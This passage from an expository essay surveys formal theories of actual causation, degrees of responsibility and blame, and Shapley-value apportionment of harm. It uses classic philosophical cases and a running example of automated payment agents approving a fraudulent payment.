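This argument for Suzy imagines a strange situation in which Billy throws straight, with nothing in the way, and his rock still doesn't hit. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) concede that fixing some facts in this way looks ad hoc at first, and defend it with an example about a loan. An applicant's gender affects the lender's decision through salary and through prejudice about who repays. To isolate the effect through salary, one can hold the lender's view of the applicant's reliability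 fixed and vary gender. In the same way, holding BH fixed isolates the effect of Suzy's throw through her own rock.

The stricter rule has a drawback in the effluent case, where one defendant's 15 units were enough to cause the injury alone and the other defendant discharged 13 units. The 2005 version also counts the 13 units as a cause if the first defendant could have discharged a smaller amount, such as 4, but the 2015 version never does. Halpern notes that the law would typically treat the smaller polluter in such a case as a contributor, and is unsure what the right answer is.

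### The payment vote

Under the 2015 version, each set of three approvals is an actual cause of the payment that five agents approved 5–0. Changing one or two approvals to rejections would not stop the payment, but changing three would, because only two approvals would remain. A single approval is only *part of a cause*, Halpern's term for a member of such a set.

| Vote | Actual causes under the 2015 version | A single approval |
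|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | Each of the 10 sets of three approvals | Part of a cause, in 6 of the 10 sets |
| 4–1 | Each of the 6 sets of two approvals | Part of a cause, in 3 of the 6 sets |
| 3–2 | Each of the 3 approvals | A cause by itself |

The NESS test also produced ten sets of three for the 5–0 vote, but only by coincidence. A NESS set must be large enough to release the payment, which always takes three approvals. A set in the 2015 version must be large enough to stop the payment if its members change their votes, which takes three members after a 5–0 vote but only two after a 4–1 vote. Halpern treats the 17–2 election the same way, counting groups of the winner's voters as causes and leaving out the loser's voters. Halpern puts the size of these groups at ten, but eight are enough, since eight switches to the loser would turn 17–2 into 9–10.

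Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each of the five approvals is a cause by itself, because it would have decided the outcome if two of the other four approvers had rejected instead. So all three versions implicate the same five votes, and none implicates a rejection.

The 2015 version also handles the backup agent, agent 4, which rejected the payment but would have approved it if agent 3 had not. If we hold agent 4 to its actual rejection and make agent 3 reject, only two approvals remain. Agent 3's approval is therefore a cause, a result that was hard to reach with NESS.

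A firm that asks whether agent 2's approval caused the loss may not be satisfied to hear that it was part of a cause. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) reports that Halpern later proposed treating "cause" and "part of a cause" as synonyms. That gives the expected answer for the vote but creates problems in other cases.

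### The assassin and the bodyguard

Hitchcock adapted an example, usually known as "bogus prevention", from the philosopher Eric Hiddleston. An assassin intends to poison a man's coffee but decides at the last minute not to. A bodyguard adds an antidote that would have neutralised the poison. The man drinks the coffee and survives. Most people say that the antidote did not cause him to survive, since there was no poison for it to act on.

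Let N be 1 if the assassin refrains, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and V be 1 if the victim survives. V is 1 if N or B is 1, and 0 otherwise. In the actual case, all three variables are 1. Under the contingency that the assassin poisons the coffee, the victim survives only with the antidote, so the antidote is a cause of survival under the 2001 and 2005 versions of the definition.

Apart from the letters, the antidote model has the same equation and actual values as the simplest model of the two rocks. Most people would call each throw a cause if the rocks had landed together, but they do not call the antidote a cause. No definition that uses only the equations and the actual values can agree with both judgments, because these are the same in both cases. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that there must be more to causality than the structural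 equations.

Halpern's first remedy was to add information about what is normal and to disregard contingencies less normal than what actually happened. Poisoning someone's coffee is arguably such a contingency.

The 2015 version offers another reply: the antidote is no longer a cause by itself, because the victim survives without it as long as the assassin refrains. Only the antidote and the assassin's restraint together are a cause. Halpern finds this not so unreasonable, since the victim would have died if both had acted otherwise. But this reply works only if part of a cause is not itself a cause, and in the 5–0 vote we had to count parts as causes. Unless we also appeal to normality, we cannot call agent 2's approval a cause and deny that the antidote was one.

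We can also add a variable, as Halpern and Pearl did for the rocks. Let P be 1 if the antidote neutralises poison, which requires both to be in the coffee, and let V be 1 if N = 1 or P = 1. If we hold P at its actual value of 0 and have the assassin poison the coffee, the victim dies. The assassin's restraint is now a cause by itself, and AC3 removes the antidote altogether.

This reply is the most convincing because it includes in the model the reason people give for their judgment, but it has to be used carefully. If two rocks hit the bottle together, someone could add a variable for "Billy's rock breaks the bottle without Suzy's", and the same calculation would remove Billy's throw from the causes. The extra variable is legitimate for the coffee because an antidote acts only on poison, whereas each rock acts on the bottle directly, but the modeller has to know this already.

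### Cases that remain difficult

The extra variable does not help in a variant of the story. Suppose the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has put in the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives, as he would have if the bodyguard had stayed at home. But if we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, he dies. All three versions of the definition therefore count the antidote as a cause of his survival, although it only countered a threat that it provoked. Halpern accepts that no version can handle this case without considering normality.

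A railway example by the philosopher Ned Hall shows the same fault. An engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track. The two tracks rejoin further on, so the train would have arrived either way. The model has one variable for "the train runs on the left track" and one for "the train runs on the right track". If we hold the left-track variable at 0 and undo the flip, the train runs on neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause of the arrival in this model.

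Appealing to normality would exclude both contingencies as too far-fetched. But the argument that Suzy's throw is a cause also depends on a strange contingency, in which Billy's accurate rock meets no obstacle and yet does not hit. In *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, Rosenberg and Glymour note that if we exclude this contingency, Suzy's throw is no longer a cause by itself. Halpern answers that the contingency is not so abnormal. The reviewers think he says so only because his theory depends on it, and the claim seems to have no other support.

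Rosenberg and Glymour's main counterexample is a murder. A gang leader orders an obedient subordinate to join in a shooting. Both fire at once, and either bullet would have killed the victim. If the leader had not fired, the subordinate would not have fired either and the victim would have lived, so the leader's shot passes the but-for test. If the subordinate alone had not fired, the victim would still have died. The two shots together fail AC3 because the leader's is enough by itself. Under the 2015 version, the subordinate's shot is therefore not even part of a cause. They call this "a morally intolerable result". Even if the subordinate obeys only with some probability, the probability that his shot was a cause is still zero.

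They grant that the same answer would be right for a machine. If one faulty component forces another into the wrong state, an engineer should replace the first. But they object to applying this answer to people unless someone can supply a general principle that separates responsibility from causation.

Halpern handles such cases by adding variables to the model. His example is a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could have started alone. If the model has separate variables for fire by lightning only, by match only and by both, then the lightning and the match are each a cause, not just part of one. The same method works for the gang. If we add a variable for "only the leader's bullet hits", hold it at its actual value of 0 and stop the subordinate from firing, the victim survives. But it would be odd if a gunman's part in a killing depended on whether the modeller had listed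 the ways the victim could die.

The difficulty arises only when the leader's own act is enough for the harm. Suppose agents 2 to 5 always copy agent 1's vote. Agent 1's approval is then a cause by itself, but the copying agents are still parts of causes. Any three of their approvals together are also a cause, because changing those three leaves only two approvals, which is too few for the harm.

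### Beckers's definition

Beckers returns to the idea behind NESS, that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Pearl also started from this idea, but Beckers argues that later work lost sight of it and moved from one counterexample to the next. Beckers formulates six meanings of "sufficient" and two of "necessary" and combines them into twelve definitions. One of these is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 version, which is therefore a kind of NESS test, but none is equivalent to the 2001 or 2005 version. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) separately formalizes Wright's own account of NESS, using a structural equation to represent the causal laws that govern an event.

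The definition that Beckers prefers works like this:

1. Take X = x together with some set W of other facts that actually held.
2. Check that they guarantee the outcome along a chain of variables. Every variable in the chain must keep its actual value, whatever values we give to the variables outside the chain.
3. Replace x with some other value x′ and keep W.
4. If the guarantee no longer holds along that chain or any part of it, X = x is a cause.

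Suzy's throw guarantees that her rock hits and the bottle shatters, whatever Billy does. Billy's throw would guarantee the shattering only if Suzy's rock missed, which it did not. In the 5–0 vote, agent 1's approval and any two others guarantee the release, but agent 1's rejection and the same two approvals would not. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so each approval is a cause by itself and the awkward category of "parts" of causes is not needed. The gang member who follows orders is also a cause, because his shot guarantees the death.

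The antidote is still a cause under this definition. It guarantees survival whatever the assassin does, and leaving it out does not.

Beckers also claims an advantage in a case that Halpern agrees his 2015 version gets wrong. Five people on a ranch vote on whether to stay at the campfire or go on a round-up. If the first two agree, they decide. If the last four agree and the first votes differently, the first decides. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so the group goes.

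Halpern thinks the first two votes should be the causes. Under his 2015 definition of causation, the first vote is a cause by itself, but the second is only part of a cause, always in combination with one of the votes to stay. The second vote therefore counts as a cause only if parts of causes count, and in that case the votes to stay are also causes of going. Halpern gets the answer he wants by adding variables that represent which rule decided the outcome.

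Beckers reports that the sufficiency-based definition selects just the first two votes with no added variables, but a calculation suggests that under this definition, too, each vote to stay is a cause of going. The first vote to go and the three votes to stay together guarantee the round-up, however the second person votes. If the second person votes to go, the first two agree and the group goes. If the second person votes to stay, the last four agree against the first, who then decides, and the group still goes. The guarantee would fail if one of the three had voted to go.

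A stronger argument for the definition comes from six versions of the shooting by Ann, Bob and Carl. In every version, Ann loads Bob's gun, Carl fires his own and the prisoner dies. The versions differ in whether Bob shoots and in how his decision relates to Carl's. The table shows whether Ann's loading is a cause of the death. In the 2015 column, a part of a cause counts as a cause.

| Bob | How the two decide | 2005 version | 2015 version | Beckers |
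|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots | Independently | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shoots | Bob does what Carl does | No | No | Yes |
| Shoots | Carl does what Bob does | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't shoot | Independently | No | No | No |
| Doesn't shoot | Bob shoots only if Carl doesn't | Yes | No | No |
| Doesn't shoot | Carl shoots only if Bob doesn't | Yes | Yes | No |

Beckers's answer depends only on whether Bob fired the gun that Ann loaded. The 2001 version is also consistent, but only because it always counts Ann's loading as a cause. Beckers allows that someone might find a principle behind the changes of verdict in the other columns. Who copies whom is causal information and might bear on the answer. But the last row is hard to defend, because nobody fired the gun and Ann's loading is part of a cause only because Carl was waiting to see what Bob did.

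### Definitions without causal models

Recent work by Halpern and Pass keeps the Halpern–Pearl definition but no longer ties it to structural equations. In their version, A is a cause of B if both happened and there is some true statement C such that, if C had still been true and A had not happened, B would not have happened. A must also contain nothing superfluous. This version can be used with any theory of what would have happened otherwise, including the philosopher David Lewis's, which is based on the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. It also covers causes that the equations cannot easily express, such as "Alice believed the vaccine was effective" or "one of the two brothers called".

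The statements allowed for C must be restricted. If C could be "A happened or B did not", everything would count as a cause of everything. That statement is true whenever A happened, and if it stays true when A does not happen, B cannot have happened either. Halpern and Pass prove that if C may only state the actual values of variables, their definition agrees with the 2015 version in any causal model.

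With Lewis's similar worlds, the 2015 version and the new definition can give different results. Bob is in a room with a bomb that a 100-digit code would disarm. He runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the 2015 version, his running away is a cause because he could have entered the right code instead. Under the new definition, with the same limit on C, the result depends on which code he would have entered if he had stayed, so his running away is not a cause if he did not know the right one. That seems better for a 100-digit code, though perhaps not for a one-digit code, which he could have found by trying them all. The difference does not affect the payment agents, which can only approve or reject.

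The new definition can also allow *backtracking*, in which a change to an event implies that something earlier was different. Suppose that in the most similar world where Billy does not throw, Suzy does not throw either. The bottle then survives, so Billy's throw counts as a cause of its shattering. Getting the usual answer, that his throw is not a cause, requires holding the background conditions fixed. The definition therefore needs an account of which worlds are similar that is as detailed as the structural equations it replaces.

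Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, take a related approach and prove that Halpern's definition can be stated in Lewis's style without mentioning interventions. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, go further by building a probabilistic theory of counterfactuals in which interventions are optional.

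### Are intuitions a sound test?

Halpern and Pearl held that the best tests of a definition are its intuitive appeal and how well it handles examples. Ten years later, Halpern wrote that he knew of no convincing way to argue that a definition was the right one, and hoped only to show that his was useful. Beckers doubts that examples can ever produce agreement, because there are too many of them and even more intuitions about them. Yet Beckers also relies on examples, rejecting one of the twelve definitions because it counts Billy's throw as a cause and another because it counts the railway switch as a cause.

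Some intuitions are strong enough to rule out a definition. If a definition implies that Billy broke the bottle, it does not capture what people mean by causing. Other intuitions are too weak to decide anything. Suppose a major and a sergeant both shout "Charge!" and a corporal, who must follow the higher rank, charges. Most writers say that the sergeant's order was not a cause. The 2005 version counts it as a cause, a result that did not trouble Halpern and Pearl, but the 2015 version does not.

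When a verdict seems wrong, we also can't tell from it alone where the mistake lies. Defenders of the Halpern–Pearl approach have responded to such verdicts by changing the definition, adding variables, appealing to normality or deciding whether parts of causes count. With so many possible responses, hardly any single example could refute the approach. Because the antidote and simultaneous-rocks examples share an equation, no definition based only on equations and actual values could match every intuition.

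Comparing definitions with intuitions is a reasonable way to eliminate bad ones but a poor way to choose among the rest. Beckers's test of consistency across near-identical cases is more demanding, because getting one famous example right is not enough to pass it. Definitions can also be judged by whether their answers help with the task at hand. Rosenberg and Glymour observe that when a machine of known design fails, there is a fact of the matter about which components caused the failure and which replacements would fix it. After a 5–0 vote, the 2015 version identifies sets of three votes as causes, which correctly implies that fixing two of the firm's agents would not have stopped the payment. If the firm instead wants a list of the agents whose votes helped to release the money, Beckers's definition gives it directly.

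## How is a degree of responsibility or blame measured?

Under the 2001 and 2005 versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition, each approval of the fraudulent payment counts as a cause whether the vote was 5–0 or 3–2. But a single agent could have stopped the payment only if the vote was 3–2. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) proposed a score that reflects this difference, called the *degree of responsibility*. An act's score is lower the more other things would have had to change to make the act decisive.

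### Counting the changes

Let k be the smallest number of other variables whose values we must change to make the outcome depend on the act. The act's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1). An act that passes the but-for test needs no changes, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. An act that is not a cause has degree 0.

Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election that one candidate wins 11–0. A supporter's vote becomes decisive only if five other supporters switch sides, which makes the result 6–5. So k is 5, and each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate had actually won 6–5, each of the six supporters would have a degree of 1, and each of the five opponents a degree of 0. After a 1001–0 victory, each supporter has a degree of 1/501.

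The payment works the same way.

| Vote | Other approvals that must change (k) | Score of each approval | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| 4–1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3–2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The score is useful to an engineer measuring a system's redundancy. A component with a degree of responsibility of 1 for the system's success is a single point of failure. If three interchangeable components each score 1/3, the system keeps working when any two of them fail. Computing exact scores is impractical except for very small systems, so Chockler describes tools that look only for causes that score above a chosen threshold.

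### How the 2015 definition changes the score

The 2015 version of the definition allows a contingency only to hold other variables at their actual values, so there are no changes to count. Halpern adapted the score in the chapter on responsibility and blame in his book *Actual Causality*, and *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) restates the adapted score. For a cause that includes the act, one adds the number of events in the cause to the number of variables held fixed. If m is the smallest possible total, the score is 1/m.

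The scores in the payment example stay the same after 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 votes. In the 5–0 case, three approvals together are a cause of the result with no variable held fixed, so each approval still scores 1/3.

The 2015 version does better on the 17–2 election in which a third candidate gets no votes. Under the original score, a supporter of the winner becomes decisive once seven others have defected to the runner-up, making it 10–9, and so scores 1/8. A supporter of the runner-up needs eight defections to the third candidate and scores 1/9. This makes people who voted against the winner almost as responsible for the victory as those who voted for it, which is absurd. The 2015 version gives the runner-up's supporters 0 and still gives the winner's supporters 1/8.

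The two counts also differ on pre-emption. When Suzy's rock reaches the bottle before Billy's, the original count gives her throw a score of 1, because the contingency holds "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value and so changes nothing. Chockler and Halpern were already uneasy about this contingency. If we disallow it, we have to imagine that Billy does not throw, and Suzy's score drops to 1/2. The newer count gives 1/2 even with the contingency allowed, because it includes the variable held fixed. But Suzy also scores 1/2 when the two rocks land together, so we can no longer tell from her score whether Billy's rock helped to break the bottle.

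The two counts also differ for agent 3 when agent 4 is its backup and approves only if agent 3 rejects. Agent 3's approval scores 1 on the original count and 1/2 on the newer one, while agents 1 and 2 score 1 on both. The newer count seems more useful here, because fixing agent 3 alone would not have stopped the payment.

### From responsibility to blame

Everything so far assumes that we know the facts and how the world works. Blame also depends on what a person could have expected. For Chockler and Halpern, a *situation* is one possible combination of a structural-equation model and a context. The *degree of blame* for an act is its expected degree of responsibility over the situations that the person considered possible before acting:

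degree of blame = sum over all situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

Tim Williamson suggested the example of a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets, the other nine hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows which is which. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks the live bullets are equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10.

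The figure of 1/10 depends on those beliefs. A marksman's degree of blame is 0 if he is wrongly certain that he has blanks, even though he alone caused the death, and 1 if he is wrongly certain that he has the live bullets, even though he did not cause it.

Chockler and Halpern allow the degree of blame to be calculated from what a person ought to have believed, because people could otherwise avoid blame by not finding things out. A doctor who unknowingly gave his patient a dangerous drug has a degree of blame of 0 relative to his own beliefs, but a high one relative to what he would have believed after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. The formula is the same in both cases, and a court has to decide which beliefs to use.

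One can also measure responsibility using what people know after the harm. Suppose Joe's insecticide raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent, and a cold costs Glenn $300. Before anyone falls ill, the spraying costs Glenn an expected $30. Once Glenn has a cold, there is a 10-in-30 chance that he would have avoided it without the spraying. Joe's expected responsibility is therefore 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

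Someone can deserve blame for an act that was not a cause. In the effluent case, where 14 units were enough for the injury, the 2015 definition counts the first defendant's 15 units as a cause but not the second defendant's 13. Halpern observes that a polluter in the second defendant's position can still bear some blame. If the second defendant had thought the first equally likely to discharge 4 or 15 units, its degree of blame would be 1/2, because in the 4-unit case the injury would not have happened without its own 13.

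### The chance of making a difference

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed a measure based on how much a person could have lowered the probability of the harm by acting differently, rather than on a count of changes. It then makes an allowance for the sacrifice that acting differently would have required.

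Let a be what the person did, a′ something else the person could have done, and c(a) and c(a′) the costs of the two actions. Let δ be the probability of the harm after a minus its probability after a′, or 0 if that is negative. The degree of blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all the alternatives. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger N is, the less a high cost reduces blameworthiness.

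Suppose six people will die if a bystander does nothing. Pulling a lever would not save the first five, but would cut the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. If pulling the lever has no downside, a bystander who does not pull it has a blameworthiness of 0 for the first five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth. A better option makes an agent blameworthy only for the outcomes it would have improved.

The cost term handles a different case, in which Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life, and does nothing. Here δ is 1, and Bob's blameworthiness depends almost entirely on the choice of N. If the cost of Bob's death is 100 and the cost of doing nothing is 0, his blameworthiness is 1/101 when N is 101 and 0.9 when N is 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective and expect N to vary from one situation to another.

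The payment example shows how the degree of blameworthiness differs from the degree of blame. Suppose an engineer switches off agent 1's fraud check to save time, so the agent approves a fraudulent payment that it would otherwise have rejected. The engineer believes that each of the other four agents will approve the payment with probability p, independently of the rest. The degree of blame is the chance of exactly two other approvals, plus half the chance of three and a third of the chance of four. Leaving cost aside, the degree of blameworthiness is just the chance of exactly two other approvals, because agent 1 decides the outcome only in that case.

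| p | Degree of blame | Degree of blameworthiness, leaving cost aside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

When the other agents are good at catching fraud, the two measures nearly agree. When they are bad at it, the engineer can truthfully argue that switching off one more check hardly mattered, and only the second measure lowers the engineer's score for that reason. If the agents had five different engineers who all reasoned this way, each engineer would score 0.05, although together they could certainly have prevented the loss.

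Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed the same problem with fishermen who each expect the others to overfish, and called it "somewhat disconcerting". As one remedy, they consider treating the fishermen as a single agent, whose blameworthiness would be close to 1, and then dividing that blame among them using Chockler and Halpern's scores. They leave the details to further research.

Someone must also supply the probabilities and costs. *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018) describes software that learns them from data about decisions, and reports tests on lung cancer staging, managing a team and trolley problems. The software can infer how much people value each outcome by assuming that they choose options with higher expected value more often. This makes the formula usable where nobody could write down all the numbers by hand. But in an office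 where everyone skips the fraud check, the software would infer that skipping it was the better option.

### What the scores leave out

Chockler and Halpern count every change equally, however large or unlikely it is. After a 5–0 vote, agent 1's approval scores 1/3 whether agents 2 and 3 came close to rejecting the payment or would have approved anything. Similarly, an imagined small cut in a factory's discharge counts as one change, and so does an imagined shutdown. If agents 2 and 3 share one settings file and the model has a variable for it, a single change reverses both votes and agent 1's score rises to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern allow a modeller to rule out unreasonable contingencies, but they do not weight the remaining ones by likelihood.

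A second complaint is that a person's score can fall because someone else also did wrong. If a project needs two tasks and one worker neglects hers, her degree of responsibility for its failure is 1. If her colleague neglects his task too, each has a degree of 1/2. The lower score correctly measures how close she came to saving the project, since her effort alone would no longer have been enough, but it makes no sense as a measure of how badly she behaved. Chockler and Halpern themselves cite the American legal principle that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury.

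They also deliberately left out intention. Their degree of blame captures a little of it, because a child who pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity, and could not have expected it to kill his father, has a degree of blame of 0. But someone who intends a death and someone who merely foresees it can get the same score.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately from blameworthiness. Roughly, a person intends an outcome of his action if he would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. Suppose a man pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one person. Leaving cost aside, he is fully blameworthy for that death under their formula. But he did not intend it, because he would still have pulled the lever if doing so had made no difference to whether that person died.

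Finally, the scores do not add up to a fixed total. If each agent's developer had to pay its degree of responsibility times the $90,000 loss, the firm would collect $150,000 after a 5–0 vote. Chockler and Halpern raise the same difficulty with a bottle worth $100. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit it together and either alone would have broken it, each child scores 1/2, and paying $50 each seems natural. If it takes both rocks to break the bottle, each child scores 1, and the same rule would make them pay $200 in total.

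### Does causation come in degrees?

A degree of responsibility is a number assigned to a cause, but this doesn't imply that causation itself comes in degrees. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, concede that a single causal contribution is all or nothing, "like being pregnant". If committee members with 35 and 20 votes pass a proposal that needs 51, the first member has more votes but is not more of a cause, since both members' votes were needed.

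Braham and van Hees argue that an act can nevertheless contribute in several ways at once, and that we can count these. Their method extends the NESS test:

1. List every set of actual acts that is sufficient for the outcome.
2. For each act, count the sets that would no longer be sufficient without it.
3. Divide that number by the total for all the acts.

In one example, a five-member committee adopts a proposal if member 1 votes for it or if at least three of the other four members do. All five vote for it. Member 1's vote is critical in 11 sets, those that combine it with at most two of the other votes. Each other member's vote is critical in 3 sets. The total is 11 + 4 × 3 = 23, so member 1's share is 11/23 and each other member's is 3/23.

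Chockler and Halpern's score is 1/3 for all five members. Member 1 becomes decisive once two of the others switch their votes, and each of the others becomes decisive once member 1 and one more member switch. The equal scores don't reflect that member 1 could have passed the proposal alone. Braham and van Hees say the score measures the extent to which there are other causes, not an act's share in producing the outcome.

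Braham and van Hees's own figures also depend on which sets we count. If we count only sets with no unnecessary members, as lawyers who use the NESS test generally do, member 1 gets 1/13 and the others get 3/13 each. They reject this version because it ranks the most powerful member last. Their reason is sensible, but it means they chose the measure partly to fit a ranking they already believed in.

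As Baron and colleagues explain, Alex Kaiserman takes a position between the two sides. He holds that causes produce an effect together, just as several people surround a tree together. Alice does not surround the tree more than Bob does, but she may contribute more to surrounding it. Likewise, one event is never more of a cause than another, but it can contribute more to causing the effect.

The disagreement has practical consequences. Sartorio's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* uses the ethics of war as an example. Theorists such as Jeff McMahan and Cécile Fabre argue that civilians are not liable to attack because they typically contribute very little to an unjust war. That argument assumes that causal contributions can be larger or smaller. If they can't, civilian immunity needs another justification.

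The usual argument that causation comes in degrees is that law, morality and science all compare causal contributions, which would make no sense if causation were all or nothing. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, for instance, thinks the law need only decide how large a causal contribution must be for liability to begin. Baron and colleagues accept the comparisons but think that something other than causation varies. Suppose a mildly careless director loses a company $1 million, a grossly negligent one loses it $100,000, and the company goes bankrupt. If the second director deserves the heavier liability, it is because they were more negligent, not because they did more to cause the bankruptcy.

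Any theory of degrees of causation has to say what makes one thing more of a cause than another, such as a greater effect on the probability of the harm. A strategy called "cutting out the middleman" bases responsibility directly on that feature, without appealing to degrees of causation. An obvious objection is that the same reasoning would do away with causation altogether, since philosophers analyse it in terms of other things too, such as what would have happened otherwise.

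Baron and colleagues admit that this strategy shows only that we can do without degrees of causation. They argue that we should do without them because the available measures conflict. For example, one contributor to a joint paper might have had the idea, another might have put in the most hours, and a third might have written most of the words. Each fact matters for a different purpose, and it seems arbitrary to call any one of them the degree of causation.

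Psychological evidence does not settle whether causation comes in degrees. People often choose the middle of the scale when experimenters ask how far one event caused another, which suggests that they think of causation as graded. But Baron and colleagues cite a 2022 study by O'Neill and others, who found that people were less confident in these middling answers than in extreme ones. They may have been unsure whether the event was a cause at all.

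This argument gives very little reason to reject 1/(k+1) as a score. The score measures how close an act is to making the difference, and someone who denies that causation has degrees can still accept that acts vary in this way. The argument does count against reading a score of 1/3 as an amount of causing.

The score may not measure closeness well. Baron and colleagues describe three bullies, X, Y and Z. Y joins in only if X goads him, and Z joins in only if X or Y goads him. They rank X as the most necessary for the bullying, then Y, then Z. Chockler and Halpern's score is 1 for X but 1/2 for both Y and Z, because a single change, removing X, is enough to make either of them decisive.

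## Can a harm be divided into shares that add up?

Degrees of responsibility rarely add up to the whole loss, so they cannot be used as shares of it. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives shares that always add up to the total. Economists have long used it to divide the costs and profits of joint ventures. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) argues that the same reasoning applies at least as well to compensation, and that the Shapley value is the best way to split what the members of a cartel owe their victims.

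### Averaging over every order

To calculate it, we first describe the case as a *cooperative game*, which consists of a list of agents and a function v that assigns a number to every subset of them, called a coalition. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, take v(S) to be the harm that would have happened if the members of coalition S had acted as they did and everyone else had behaved properly. Only the full group's value is the harm that actually happened.

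Behaving properly here means rejecting the $90,000 payment. So v(S) is $90,000 if S contains at least three agents that approved it, and 0 otherwise. An agent's *marginal contribution* to a coalition is the coalition's value with the agent minus its value without the agent.

To find each agent's Shapley value, we let the agents join a coalition one at a time, charge each its marginal contribution to the coalition, and average its charge over all possible orders. After a 5–0 vote, the third agent to join turns two approvals into three, so we charge it the full $90,000. Each agent comes third in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so its Shapley value is $18,000. After a 4–1 or 3–2 vote, we charge the third approving agent to join. An agent that rejected never changes the value of any coalition, so it pays nothing.

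| Vote | Shapley value of each approval | Sum | Degree of responsibility of each approval | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1/5 ($18,000) | 1 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| 4–1 | 1/4 ($22,500) | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3–2 | 1/3 ($30,000) | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With n agents in the game and s agents in coalition S, the general formula is

share of agent i = sum over all S containing i of [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

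The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the other members of S join before agent i and everyone else joins after it. In the 5–0 case, agent 1 makes a difference to six coalitions of three. Each has a weight of 2! × 2!/5! = 1/30, so agent 1's share is 6/30, or 1/5.

Those six coalitions are the same sets that make agent 1's approval a cause under the NESS test. As Ferey and Dehez explain, the but-for test uses only an agent's marginal contribution to the full group, which is zero for every approval after a 5–0 vote. The Shapley value also includes contributions to smaller groups. As long as extra wrongdoing can't reduce the harm, an act has a share above zero exactly when it passes the NESS test.

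The Shapley value also distinguishes between unequal contributors that have the same degree of responsibility. In Braham and van Hees's committee, where member 1 alone or any three of the others could pass the proposal, the Shapley value is 3/5 for member 1 and 1/10 for each of the others. Braham and van Hees's own shares, 11/23 and 3/23, are less unequal because their method weights all coalitions equally, like a rival measure called the Banzhaf index.

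### Three axioms

There are many ways to make shares add up, so we need a reason to prefer this one. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies three conditions, or *axioms*:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up exactly to the total.
- *Symmetry*: the shares do not depend on the agents' names, so interchangeable agents get equal shares.
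- *Strong monotonicity*: if an agent's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, its share is at least as large too.

These axioms imply that an agent's share depends only on its own marginal contributions, and that an agent that never adds to the harm gets no share. The proof then builds any game from simple ones, in each of which a particular set of agents does harm only if all of them act. Adding a simple game does not change the marginal contributions of agents outside its set, so their shares stay the same. Agents that belong to every set are interchangeable, so they divide the rest of the harm equally, and the axioms therefore determine every agent's share.

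Young stated the theorem for games in which separate groups together do at least as much harm as the sum of what each would do alone. Two fires that could each have burned down the same house do not meet that condition, but the theorem holds without it. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses what the axioms mean in law. Efficiency is easy to justify there, because a victim should recover the whole loss and no more.

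Blame is different, since there may not be a fixed amount of it to divide. If two people independently decide to kill a man and shoot him at the same moment, few would say that each is only half as much to blame as a lone killer. Yet each person's Shapley value, like their degree of responsibility, can fall when more wrongdoers join.

Symmetry can also be unfair. Suppose one engineer switched off an agent's fraud check to help a thief, and another disabled a second agent's check with a typo. Their agents' approvals are interchangeable in the game, so the two engineers get equal shares. Ferey and Dehez quote a later warning from Young that symmetry is not plausible when people differ in some other respect that should affect the division. They therefore give people weights based on how badly they behaved, which produces a *weighted* Shapley value.

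### The fishermen

In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), Friedenberg and Halpern applied the Shapley value to blame. They wanted to solve a problem about fishermen who each expect the others to overfish, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had left open.

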